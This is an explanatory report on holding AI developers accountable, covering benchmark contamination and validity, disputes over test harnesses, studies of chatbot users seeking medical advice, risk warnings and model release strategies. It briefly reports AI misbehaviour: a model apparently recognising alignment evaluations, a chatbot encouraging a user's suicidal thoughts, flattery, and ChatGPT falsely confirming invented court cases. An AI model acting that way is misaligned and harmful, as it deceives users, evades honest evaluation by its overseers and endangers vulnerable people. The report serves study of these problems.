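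To test how bad the problem could get, Hasan and colleagues trained BART, an old and very small language model, on the published answers to nine of HELM Lite's ten scenarios. One version, about 2,500 times smaller than GPT-3, beat the best score on the leaderboard in all nine. On MMLU it scored 88.5 per cent, against 80.9 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An even smaller version scored 92 per cent on medical exam questions, against 86 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both versions scored zero on the tenth scenario, which consisted of science questions they had not seen.

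This was a deliberate worst case, and it does not show that any developer has cheated this way. Cheating on that scale would be easy to catch, because almost any new question would expose it. It would be harder to detect in the imagined model that scored 76 per cent, because that model is fairly good.

The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret. MLCommons grades chatbots on hidden prompts and gives developers a separate set for practice. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, reports record scores only on unpublished question sets. But outsiders can then no longer inspect the questions or re-mark the answers, as they could with HELM. They have to trust the body that runs the test, which is still better than trusting the developer if that body is independent.

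### How benchmarks wear out

Even an uncontaminated benchmark loses value as models improve. Once all the leading models score above 95 per cent, the differences between them are mostly noise. Zhu and colleagues tried to measure this for 158 benchmarks, using an index that combines how clearly a benchmark separates models, how much room for improvement is left and how many capable models have published scores on it.

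McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, looked at how a benchmark might mislead someone who relies on it to make a decision. They identified 57 ways this can happen and 196 precautions against them, then scored 26 benchmarks on the precautions taken. They call the result BenchRisk.

One of the 57 dangers is that developers can run a test as often as they like and adjust their models until the score rises. McGregor and colleagues rated the severity of this at 0.8 out of 1, and assumed that it will happen unless the benchmark's makers prevent it. MLCommons restricts how often developers can run AILuminate, which McGregor and colleagues estimated cuts the likelihood by 70 per cent. This reduces the risk from 0.8 to 0.24 (0.8 × 0.3), so AILuminate scores 0.56 points. WinoGrande, an older common-sense test that anyone can download, scores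 zero. McGregor and colleagues then rescaled the totals so that 100 means the makers have dealt with every known risk.

Of the 26 benchmarks, only AILuminate (75) and the private version of ARC-AGI (52) scored above 28 for longevity, which is protection against losing value over time. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores to the aims of academic researchers, who publish their data so that others can repeat the work.

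The two assessments cover several of the same tests, and comparing them is instructive:

| Benchmark | Subject | BenchRisk average (0–100) | BenchRisk longevity (0–100) | Benchmark Health Index rank (of 158) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 40 | 11 | 1 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 49 | 6 | 113 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 40 | 11 | 126 |
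| GSM8K | School mathematics | 31 | 5 | 140 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 42 | 5 | 142 |

MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam have the same BenchRisk scores but are at opposite ends of the health index, probably because BenchRisk measures how well a test is protected, while the index measures whether it still works. Humanity's Last Exam is newer and much harder than MMLU, but it is no better protected than MMLU was.

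A high rank can also go out of date quickly. Zhu and colleagues placed ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, fifth using data that ended in April 2026. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent on it, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

Neither assessment is fully independent. Several of the people behind BenchRisk also worked on AILuminate, which received the highest average score, 74. Some of the researchers behind the health index work for Alibaba, which develops its own models. BenchRisk also relies on expert judgement, and when five of its researchers separately scored the same benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. McGregor and colleagues also plan to let benchmark makers score their own benchmarks without supplying evidence, which would allow the same kind of unsupported claims that benchmarks are supposed to prevent developers from making about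 their models.

A benchmark that the best models all pass can still be useful for accountability. Researchers want tests that separate those models, but a regulator or a pharmacy may want a minimum standard that every acceptable model meets. If all the leading models score 99 per cent on basic questions about drug interactions, the test would still reveal the weakness of a new model that scored 80 per cent.

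### Whether the score measures the right thing

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. A benchmark can have secret questions and plenty of room for models to score higher, and still lack validity. In HELM, for example, Liang and colleagues used two standard sets of news articles to test how well models summarise, and found that the automatic scores largely did not reflect differences in quality that the researchers could see.

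People often judge a model's "reasoning" or "safety" from a few thousand questions, which cannot cover everything those words suggest. McGregor and colleagues found that 16 of the 26 benchmarks they examined had no safeguards against defining a task more broadly than the benchmark could properly cover. Ni, Chen and colleagues reviewed 283 benchmarks in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) and reported that cultural and linguistic biases make many of them unfair, and that fixed questions are a poor guide to how models perform in changing situations. They also warned that language models used as judges may favour answers that resemble their own. AILuminate's makers check their automatic judges against human ratings, which reduces this risk without removing it.

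For a developer's accountability, the important question is usually how its model affects the people who use it. Medical benchmarks have predicted this poorly, since a model that passes an exam may still fail to help a patient who describes the symptoms badly. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, as a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 apparently did. It considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

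### One model, several scores

Liang and colleagues warned in 2022 that the best way to pose a question differs from model to model, so identical conditions may not be fair to all of them. In 2026, OpenAI and ARC Prize argued publicly over this issue.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. A language model plays through a harness, software that passes it the state of the game and controls what it can remember between moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the standard harness. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the harness was at fault, because the score tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and summarise old material instead of losing it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6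 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores use one setup, without any company's special settings, to keep the comparison fair.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 99.9 per cent in one adapted to OpenAI's settings. In the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on the reasoning effort the testers set. OpenAI based its announcement on the 99.9 per cent score, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out.

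The pattern continued with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It scored 100 per cent in the adapted setup and 70.3 per cent in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Both figures are valid for different purposes. A customer who will use OpenAI's settings wants to know how the model performs with them, while someone comparing several companies' models needs the same setup for each. Comparing a figure from one setup with a figure from the other is misleading. ARC Prize's results list shows 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6 and 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 in the same column, which suggests a rise of 92 points in two months. In the standard harness the rise was about 55 points, which is still very large.

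An outside body ran the test and published both numbers, so OpenAI could not present its preferred one as the only result. That is a gain for accountability, but this kind of outside testing has become expensive. The best standard run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000, more than two-thirds of what HELM spent on commercial access to test models on 42 scenarios. Few universities could afford to repeat that for every new model on every important test.

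The choice of metric matters as much in 2026 as it did for HELM. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, records how often a model is right and whether it guesses or admits that it does not know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came second for accuracy but guessed on 59 per cent of the questions that it could not answer correctly. The firm's October figures were 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm did not run all of these models at the same level of effort, which may explain part of the difference.

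Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions about medicines. An accuracy table would give them the same score. If the first model guesses on 59 per cent of the other 40 questions and the second on 4 per cent, the first would give about 24 wrong answers and the second about two. A pharmacy's customers would be much safer with the second model, but the pharmacy would learn this only from a test that counts wrong answers separately from "I don't know" responses.

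## How can risks to users be studied, and what should users be told?

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argued in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that tests of a model alone cannot establish that it is safe, because whether a capability leads to harm depends on who is using the system, for what purpose and in what circumstances. An invented fact is harmless in a short story but may do a great deal of damage in an answer about a dose. A benchmark can measure how often a model gives wrong answers about medicines, but not whether a customer will believe one and take the tablets.

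The researchers all worked at Google DeepMind, and Laura Weidinger had also led the work on the 2021 list of 21 risks. They took the argument from safety engineering. Engineers who handled hazardous materials in closed processes used to examine each component separately and add up the results. This method works badly where people and software interact freely, because the combination can fail even when every part does what its designer intended. In the pharmacy example, the model and the instruction to keep replies short might each pass inspection when examined separately.

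### Three layers of testing

Weidinger and colleagues proposed testing each risk at three layers, each covering more of the context than the last. Capability tests examine the system itself, including its training data and filters. Human interaction tests examine people using the system. Systemic impact tests look for effects on institutions, the economy or the environment, some of which appear only after many people have adopted a system. Researchers can work on all three layers at once.

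Misinformation was their worked example:

| Layer | Question about misinformation | One way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the system state falsehoods, and do they look credible? | Check its statements against reference works |
| Human interaction | Do people believe the falsehoods or act on them? | Show people the output in an experiment and measure what they believe afterwards |
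| Systemic impact | Does public knowledge, or trust in it, suffer? | Track trust in the media, or how much false synthetic material circulates |

A poor result at one layer does not necessarily cause problems at the next. A realistic video of a cat scuba diving is false, but it will fool hardly anyone. A believable falsehood about a medicine is more dangerous, and how many people it misleads depends partly on what they already know and how much they trust the source. The third layer is the hardest to test because trust in the media can fall for many reasons. Researchers also cannot measure such effects until the system is in wide use, which is too late to inform the decision to release it.

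### Most tests stop at the model

A DeepMind team collected every safety evaluation of generative AI it knew of up to 10 October 2023. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reported that 85.6 per cent tested capability, while only 9.1 per cent examined people using a system and 5.3 per cent examined wider effects.

About 75 per cent of the evaluations dealt only with text. Four dealt with audio and none with video. The team found 83 evaluations of representation harms, which include stereotypes and the misrepresentation of social groups. Of these, 60 covered only text, and 17 per cent tested whether a system associates certain jobs with men or women. Age, disability, religion, nationality and social class received far less attention. Some tests also measured the wrong thing. For example, one test of stereotyping included the harmless association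 of "Norwegian" with "salmon".

In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with a more systematic search that ran to December 2023. They found more than 200 evaluations and the same gaps. They thought one reason for the gaps was that AI practitioners know automated benchmarks well and prefer them.

These surveys could count only published work. Companies often test products on users during development but, as Weidinger and colleagues noted, do not commonly disclose the results. Developers may therefore know more about their users than the 9.1 per cent figure suggests.

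Research on health chatbots has a similar gap. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found 96 studies of members of the public seeking health information. Most assessed the chatbots' answers or asked people for their opinions, and few observed what people did.

Experiments with people require time, money and ethical review, and they may expose participants to harm. A developer can instead monitor how customers use a released product, which is cheaper and more realistic but rarely shows what caused a problem.

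Weidinger and Isaac gave model developers the main responsibility for capability tests, and gave companies that build applications the main responsibility for human interaction tests. This makes some sense for a company such as a pharmacy, which knows its customers. It is also convenient for model developers, because it leaves them with the tests they already run. The division does not excuse OpenAI or Google from studying users, since both run their own chatbots.

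### Recording who is at risk

A pharmacy cannot tell from a list of general risks which ones apply to its chatbot. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) presents a short form for working this out. The paper distinguishes hazards, harms and risks. Bleach is a hazard, a chemical burn is a harm, and the risk is how likely the burn is and how bad it would be.

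Each card describes one risk, including who could be harmed, how, and what must happen for the harm to occur. It also cites evidence and gives a sample prompt with a harmful reply. Those at risk fall into five groups: the company that provides the model, the developers who handle its output, the readers, anyone who publishes the text, and the people whom the text describes. People in the last group are especially vulnerable because they may never learn that the text exists.

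A card for the pharmacy might describe wrong advice about drug interactions. The customer risks injury and the pharmacy risks a lawsuit. The injury can occur only if the customer takes the drugs without checking elsewhere. That last entry is useful because the pharmacy can study how many customers check.

Assessors choose the cards that fit a product and then try by hand to produce each kind of harmful reply. Derczynski and colleagues ask them to record failed attempts as well as successful ones, since ten harmful replies in 20 attempts is a much higher rate than ten in 20,000. They also want the assessors to be independent of the company that provides the model and to include members of the groups at risk.

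The cards are better suited to planning an assessment than to holding a particular developer to account. They do not name the model that produced each sample reply, because models change quickly and an old reply may no longer be typical. The first set also left out risks with no documented harm, which excluded speculation but also excluded harms that nobody had looked for.

### What happened when people asked chatbots about symptoms

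One of the most thorough studies of chatbot users is Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024 and ran the experiment as follows:

1. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache on a night out at the cinema.
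2. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the medical conditions that each scenario might involve.
3. The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, such as that of the National Health Service.
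4. Participants imagined that they were the patient in up to two scenarios. For each, they chose one of five options, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases.

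The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the people with chatbots. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, that means about 47 per cent of the control group did.

The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose what to do. Overall, 43 per cent of responses were right, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. The models were also much weaker on this question. Working alone, they chose the best option in only 56.3 per cent of cases, so even perfect communication would have left many people with the wrong advice.

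Participants in this experiment were paid £2.25 to role-play, and none of them were ill. Real patients may describe pain better than someone who has only read about it, because they can feel where it is, but fear may also make them describe it worse. The experiment therefore gives a better idea of how conversations with chatbots go wrong than of how often real patients come to harm.

### Two breakdowns in communication

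The transcripts showed that information was lost twice, first on its way to the model and then on its way back.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The first breakdown happened largely because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the opening message was incomplete in 16. In seven of those, the person supplied more symptoms later. One participant whose scenario described gallstones did not tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

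Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. Only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The sudden onset matters a great deal to a doctor, but someone without medical training could easily leave it out.

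The second breakdown came after the model had made a correct suggestion. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 per cent were relevant, so participants were only slightly better at picking out the relevant suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

Participants did not necessarily notice that the chatbot had failed to help them. Those who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical questions, although they had done no better at choosing what to do and worse at naming medical conditions. A company that judged its product by customer satisfaction would have missed the problem.

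### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these failures. They first gave the models 236 questions from medical licensing exams about the same conditions. The models usually passed, but their scores were poor predictors of how well people would do when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20 per cent of its users succeeded in the matching scenario. An exam question supplies all the relevant facts, and the model's answer is final, so neither breakdown can occur.

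The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than real people. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never. Their success at naming conditions in each scenario was unrelated to how difficult real people found it.

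A better benchmark might still catch part of the problem. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the data from the experiment to divide the gap into steps:

| What the test includes | Success in naming a condition | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete scenarios written by doctors | 95% | – |
| Single questions written by participants | 83% | 12 points |
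| Whole conversations with participants | 64% | 19 points |
| Participants' own final answers | 34% | 30 points |

A benchmark made from ordinary people's questions and conversations could reveal the first two losses, which total 31 points, but not the last 30 points, which depend on what people decide after reading the replies. Raman and colleagues warn that the split comes from one study and that taking the steps in a different order could change the size of each loss. Still, the analysis suggests that a developer could sensibly fix whatever a realistic benchmark reveals before paying for an experiment with people to find the rest.

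### Whether newer models do better

The three models in the experiment date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but did not know whether users would benefit. A model that asked about missing symptoms could fix much of the first breakdown. The second may be harder to fix because it depends on how people choose among suggestions.

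Evidence from 2026 is mixed, and much of it still comes from tests without users. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested how well chatbots judge the urgency of psychiatric cases. In one set of results, each model answered 112 prompts, split equally among four levels of urgency. GPT-5.4 was right in 42.9 per cent of cases, barely more than GPT-4o's 42.0 per cent. Both recognised all 28 of the most urgent cases, and when they misjudged the others, they tended to overestimate the urgency.

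That is the safer kind of error, though it could send many people to emergency departments unnecessarily. The test itself may also account for some of the errors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way researchers pose such questions affects how often models seem to fail.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied 46 physicians who assess skin conditions. Each answered 16 questions with help from a language model that cited its sources, without being told that some of its answers and citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall, but they also relied on the model when they should not have. If trained doctors rely on a model too much even with the sources in front of them, it seems optimistic to expect a pharmacy's customers to catch a chatbot's mistakes.

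Raman and colleagues describe an experiment by Abaluck and others in which a language model advised health workers who test patients for diseases such as malaria. The workers rethought some decisions and preferred the notes they wrote with the model's help, but they did not get better at directing tests to the patients who needed them.

People without medical training may also struggle to tell good answers from bad ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the kinds of questions patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the chatbots, but the laypeople rated them all favourably. When physicians rated ChatGPT's answers more accurate and complete, laypeople tended to find them harder to understand. The groups were very small, but the result fits the second breakdown.

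### Emotional reliance and distress

A half-hour experiment can detect bad medical advice but not a dependence that develops over months. Weidinger and colleagues therefore recommended following users over time to study risks such as social isolation, which may become visible only between conversations.

*How Should Companies Communicate the Risks of Large Language Models to Users?* (Cleaveland and Newman, 2023) describes the case of a Belgian man who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. The chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The case shows a kind of failure that developers can test for, but it cannot show how common such conversations are or what would have happened without the chatbot. Families have since taken developers to court over similar deaths.

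Finding out how often chatbots make people worse is difficult because people who are already lonely or distressed may use them more. A developer's records could show that heavy users are lonelier than others, but not whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first. Researchers could instead randomly assign volunteers to different amounts or kinds of use and measure their loneliness before and after. This would show whether the chatbot use caused the change, but no ethics committee should let researchers give a vulnerable person a chatbot they expect to do harm.

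Rare harms are also hard to study. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users and one in 1,000 becomes seriously distressed while using it. That is 100,000 people, but an experiment with 1,000 volunteers would probably include only one or two of them, if any. Only the company that runs the chatbot has enough conversations to study such a problem well. Outsiders would need access to those records, with protection for users' privacy, or at least a detailed account of how the company counted cases.

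User ratings are a poor substitute for studying risks to users, because people may enjoy a chatbot that flatters them. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users.

### What ChatGPT's users were told

Developers can also warn users about the risks they know of. Cleaveland and Newman, of the University of California, Berkeley, examined what companies told their users in June 2023 and found that OpenAI showed its customers far less about risks than it knew. OpenAI had published a 60-page system card for GPT-4 that described many risks and acknowledged that its safeguards were limited and in some cases brittle. People who opened ChatGPT saw only three short limitations: it might occasionally produce incorrect information, it might occasionally produce harmful or biased content, and it had limited knowledge of events after 2021.

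Google's Bard was even less explicit. Users had to find a separate page of frequently asked questions to learn more about its limitations.

Cleaveland and Newman gave OpenAI credit for the system card but doubted that an average user would find it relevant. A longer opening screen would not have solved the problem, since few people would read 60 pages before asking a question. The more serious fault was that the three limitations on the opening screen gave people little to act on. For example, users could not tell from the word "occasionally" how often the chatbot was wrong on the subject they were asking about.

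In another of their examples, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and submitted several court cases that it had invented. He had tried to check them by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were. He needed to know that the chatbot could invent cases and then confirm that they were real, and that he should look them up in a legal database. A warning that the chatbot might be wrong would not have told him that his check was worthless.

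Cleaveland and Newman drew on decades of research into how organisations communicate risk to recommend that companies discuss risks with users, give them information they can act on, and keep measuring whether the messages work. The last recommendation is the most demanding, because a company may discover that its warnings have no effect.

### Whether warnings change what people do

Researchers have published little about whether a chatbot's standard disclaimer changes anyone's behaviour. The nearest evidence comes from a study of short educational materials, *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had not been to university. Some watched an animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, while others saw a set of images. The researchers then asked how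 likely they were to use ChatGPT in various situations and analysed the answers of 592 people.

For the riskier situations, the average intention to use ChatGPT was 2.42 out of 5 in the group that saw an animation and 2.69 in the group that saw images. The format of a message can therefore make some difference, though here it was only about a quarter of a point. People reported these intentions straight after seeing the message, and may behave differently when they actually have a symptom such as chest pains at night.

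Even a warning that people notice can have side effects. Weidinger and colleagues pointed to research in which labelling some false news stories made the unlabelled ones seem more believable. Similarly, if a chatbot attached a warning to only some of its medical answers, users might assume that someone had checked the rest. The effect may not carry over to chatbots, which differ from news stories, but a developer could test for it fairly easily by showing the warnings to some users and not to others.

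The symptom experiment suggests a more basic limit to warnings. A notice that the chatbot may be wrong would not have helped people who left out an important symptom. It might have made the second breakdown worse, by leading people to distrust correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. A more useful message would have listed what to include, such as when the pain started and how quickly it came on. It would be better still if the chatbot asked for these details.

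This also applies to the customer who takes warfarin. A warning at the bottom of the screen that answers may contain errors leaves the customer to guess which answers are wrong. The chatbot would prevent the mistake by asking about other medicines before it mentions ibuprofen, whether or not the customer had read the warning.

### Who carries the burden

Birhane and Raji objected in 2022 that developers were making the public find their products' faults. A similar objection applies to warnings, which make users responsible for avoiding those faults. A disclaimer takes little work to publish but leaves millions of users to check every answer themselves. The people least able to check, such as those who cannot easily see a doctor, may also have the most reason to ask a chatbot.

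The objection is a good one against warnings that replace repairs. Safety engineers generally prefer to remove or guard a hazard and use warnings for the remaining danger. By that standard, a developer that knows its model confuses two drugs should correct the model or stop it from answering such questions. Just telling users to consult a pharmacist would be a weak response, especially from a pharmacy.

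Developers should still tell users where a model tends to fail, because some errors will remain after any repair and people deciding whether to rely on the model have a right to know. Without warnings, users would have the same burden and less information. A specific warning can also help hold a developer to account, because it is evidence that the developer knew about the risk when it released the product.

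A disclaimer mainly protects the developer if the developer can use it to blame users who ignore it. Developers could instead be required to show, before relying on a warning, that ordinary users in a study understand it and act on it. That would return much of the responsibility to the developer, who would have to change the product whenever the warning failed.

Warnings on the screen do not protect people who never use the product. For example, a chatbot can invent a crime and attribute it to a real person who has never used it. To protect people like this, the developer has to change the model, restrict who can use it or decide not to release it.

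## How openly should a model be released?

Developers can limit who uses a model without withholding it completely. Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report on the release of its early model GPT-2, later joined Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. In a February 2023 paper, she arranged the ways of releasing a model along a gradient with six levels, using systems that developers had announced since 2018.

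### Six levels of access

| Level | What outsiders can examine | What the developer can still control or withdraw | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Only what the developer publishes, which may be its best results | Everything, including whether anyone knows that the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | The versions released so far; selected partners may see more | The timing of later stages and who takes part in them | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
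| Hosted | The replies to whatever they type into a website or app | User accounts, filters and the model itself | OpenAI's ChatGPT |
| API | The replies to large numbers of automated requests, and sometimes the effects of further training | The same things, plus the number of requests each customer can make | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, and how the model behaves after someone alters it | Very little, although a licence can forbid some uses | Meta's OPT-175B |
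| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and records of how the developer built the model | Very little, as with a downloadable model | BLOOM, from the BigScience research group |

The examples reflect how each developer first released its model. GPT-2 has been free to download since 2019. A staged release can end at any of the more open levels, because the term describes only the process of widening access.

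API access can reveal more than the developer has announced. Outsiders used testing software from EleutherAI, a collective that builds open models, to work out the sizes of the different versions of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. Outsiders can examine much more of a downloadable model, but only if they have the hardware to run it, and ordinary computers cannot run the largest models.

Except at the two ends of the gradient, a developer must also decide whether to give access to everyone or only to people it approves, which Solaiman calls gating. Gating works fairly well for an API, but a gated download depends on every recipient keeping the file private. Stability AI planned to offer a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days after the release began in 2022.

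### The model and the evidence about it

Solaiman separates access to a model from access to the material that outsiders need to analyse its risks. That material includes the training data, the reasons for choosing it, information about the workers who helped to adapt the model, and the results of the developer's own tests. Other material, such as the training code and settings, would help someone build a copy. Some items belong in both groups. For example, a researcher needs the training data whether the aim is to look for bias or to reproduce the model.

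Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot ran on a downloadable model. A researcher could ask it thousands of questions about warfarin and measure how often it gives dangerous answers. But the researcher would need the developer's test records to find out whether the developer had noticed the problem in its own tests and released the model anyway. A developer can publish or withhold those records whether or not it makes the model downloadable.

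Developers have some legitimate reasons to withhold training data and code. The data can contain private information or text that belongs to someone else, and criminals can adapt the code. These reasons apply much less to test results, which developers could usually publish without exposing anyone's data.

### Power, scrutiny and control

Releasing a model openly spreads power and lets more people examine it, while keeping it closed lets the developer limit misuse. Solaiman discusses several considerations on each side, three of which bear directly on accountability.

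She worries that power is concentrated in a few rich companies, because only they have the data, computing power and commercial reach to build leading models and deploy them widely. Those companies influence how the models behave and where research goes next, and the people most affected by the models rarely work at them. Gated access barely changes this, because the company still chooses who gets access.

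Greater access also makes a model easier to audit, but auditors still need technical skill. They also have few tools for examining training sets as large as those of modern models, so even a fully open model may go largely unexamined.

Solaiman considers it unclear who should answer when a model harms someone, and notes that a more open model is likely to reach more people and so has more chances to do harm. The level of access affects what a developer can fairly answer for. OpenAI can see what people do with ChatGPT and can stop them, so it has little excuse for a misuse that continues for months. Meta cannot see what people do with their own copies of OPT-175B, but it chose to give up that control and should at least have to justify the choice.

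Solaiman found that developers became more closed after GPT-2. They tended to release language models with fewer than six billion parameters (weights) openly, while large companies usually restricted their more powerful ones. The companies may have been cautious, or they may have wanted to protect a valuable product. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, so a company can present a commercial decision as a safety measure.

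### GPT-2 and the nine-month release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

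*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to GPT-2 to study misuse, bias and detection. Researchers at Cornell University picked the most readable of GPT-2's fake news stories and showed them to people. People found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 per cent of the time, and stories from the two largest versions credible around 75 per cent of the time, about the same as real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the middle two, which suggested that the final release would add relatively little danger.

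A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that it could produce text consistent with each ideology. OpenAI built a detector that recognised text from the full model with about 95 per cent accuracy. OpenAI also monitored online forums for signs of misuse, and found some discussion of misuse but no clear sharing of malicious code. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring could miss governments and skilled criminals.

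Meanwhile, other people were building their own versions of OpenAI's model. A student in Munich made a copy and decided against publishing it. A group at Brown University published theirs in August, partly to show that the model could be reproduced. OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rely on secrecy, since a determined group could reproduce the model anyway. A developer that withholds a model can delay its spread only until competitors catch up.

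The nine months let OpenAI learn from each version before releasing the next, and it published its reasons. But OpenAI chose the partners and judged for itself whether the evidence was good enough. Solaiman and colleagues found it difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication, and called for frameworks to help developers do it. The lack of visible misuse could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger had been small.

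*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) proposed that outsiders audit models during a staged release, and that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Auditors who get their access from the developer may fear losing it if they publish something unflattering. A board would reduce that pressure and could admit people the developer would not have thought to invite.

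### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of a new language model, LLaMA, to researchers who applied for them. LLaMA matched or beat GPT-3 on some benchmarks despite being smaller, according to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak*. Within days someone had leaked the weights publicly. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) reports that a user called "llamanon" posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous forum.

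In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive that the company should have expected the leak and appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risks (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and whether it had considered offering an API instead. They also complained that Meta had published few details about its testing, and far less than OpenAI had published about its closed models.

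The senators' evidence of harm was weaker than their evidence of carelessness. They reported that LLaMA would write a scam message asking for money while posing as someone's son, but ChatGPT refused. However, LLaMA was a base model, while ChatGPT was a finished product that OpenAI had trained to refuse such requests. The senators also acknowledged that criminals had misused ChatGPT.

The leak showed that a gated download is a weak form of control. Once many people have a copy, one of them can make it public, so a developer should assess the risks as though it were releasing the weights to everyone. OpenAI was still successfully controlling access to GPT-3 and ChatGPT through its own servers, so The Decoder went too far in suggesting that people who thought responsible deployment had already failed might have a good case.

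VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Meta went on to release the weights of Llama 2 in July.

### Whether open weights make a developer answerable

Open weights give investigators a fixed copy of the model to test. A developer can replace a hosted model before a customer's lawsuit reaches court, but someone who has downloaded the weights can repeat a test years later and publish the result without the developer's permission.

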